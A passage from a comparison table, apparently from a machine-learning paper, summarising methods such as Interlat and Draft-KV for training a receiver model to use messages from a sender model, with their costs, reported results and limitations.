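| Separation loss, Interlat | Outputs after matched and mismatched messages | An extra receiver pass per example | Success on seen tasks was 70.48% with it and 58.81% without | Rewards harm from wrong messages |
| Copying first, Draft-KV | The receiver's output and the text behind the message | 16,000 updates before any training on answers | Matched accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 12.67 points higher | Does not make a redundant message useful |
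| Guard, Draft-KV | Losses after a mismatched message and after none | An extra receiver pass, plus a loss under silence that can be stored | Mismatched loss was 1.71 nats instead of 3.72 | Did not prevent large harm when the evidence was split |
| Paired facts, Gazzaev and colleagues | The same prompt with different sender facts and answers | Data with facts that can be separated | 72.9% matched, 9.3% mismatched | No detectable benefit on a new task without retraining |
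| Hidden question, Chen and colleagues | No direct comparison; the question is visible in some examples and hidden in others | A new adapter for each pair of models | At least 81.58% on GSM8K with the question hidden | May not increase use of the message when the question is visible |
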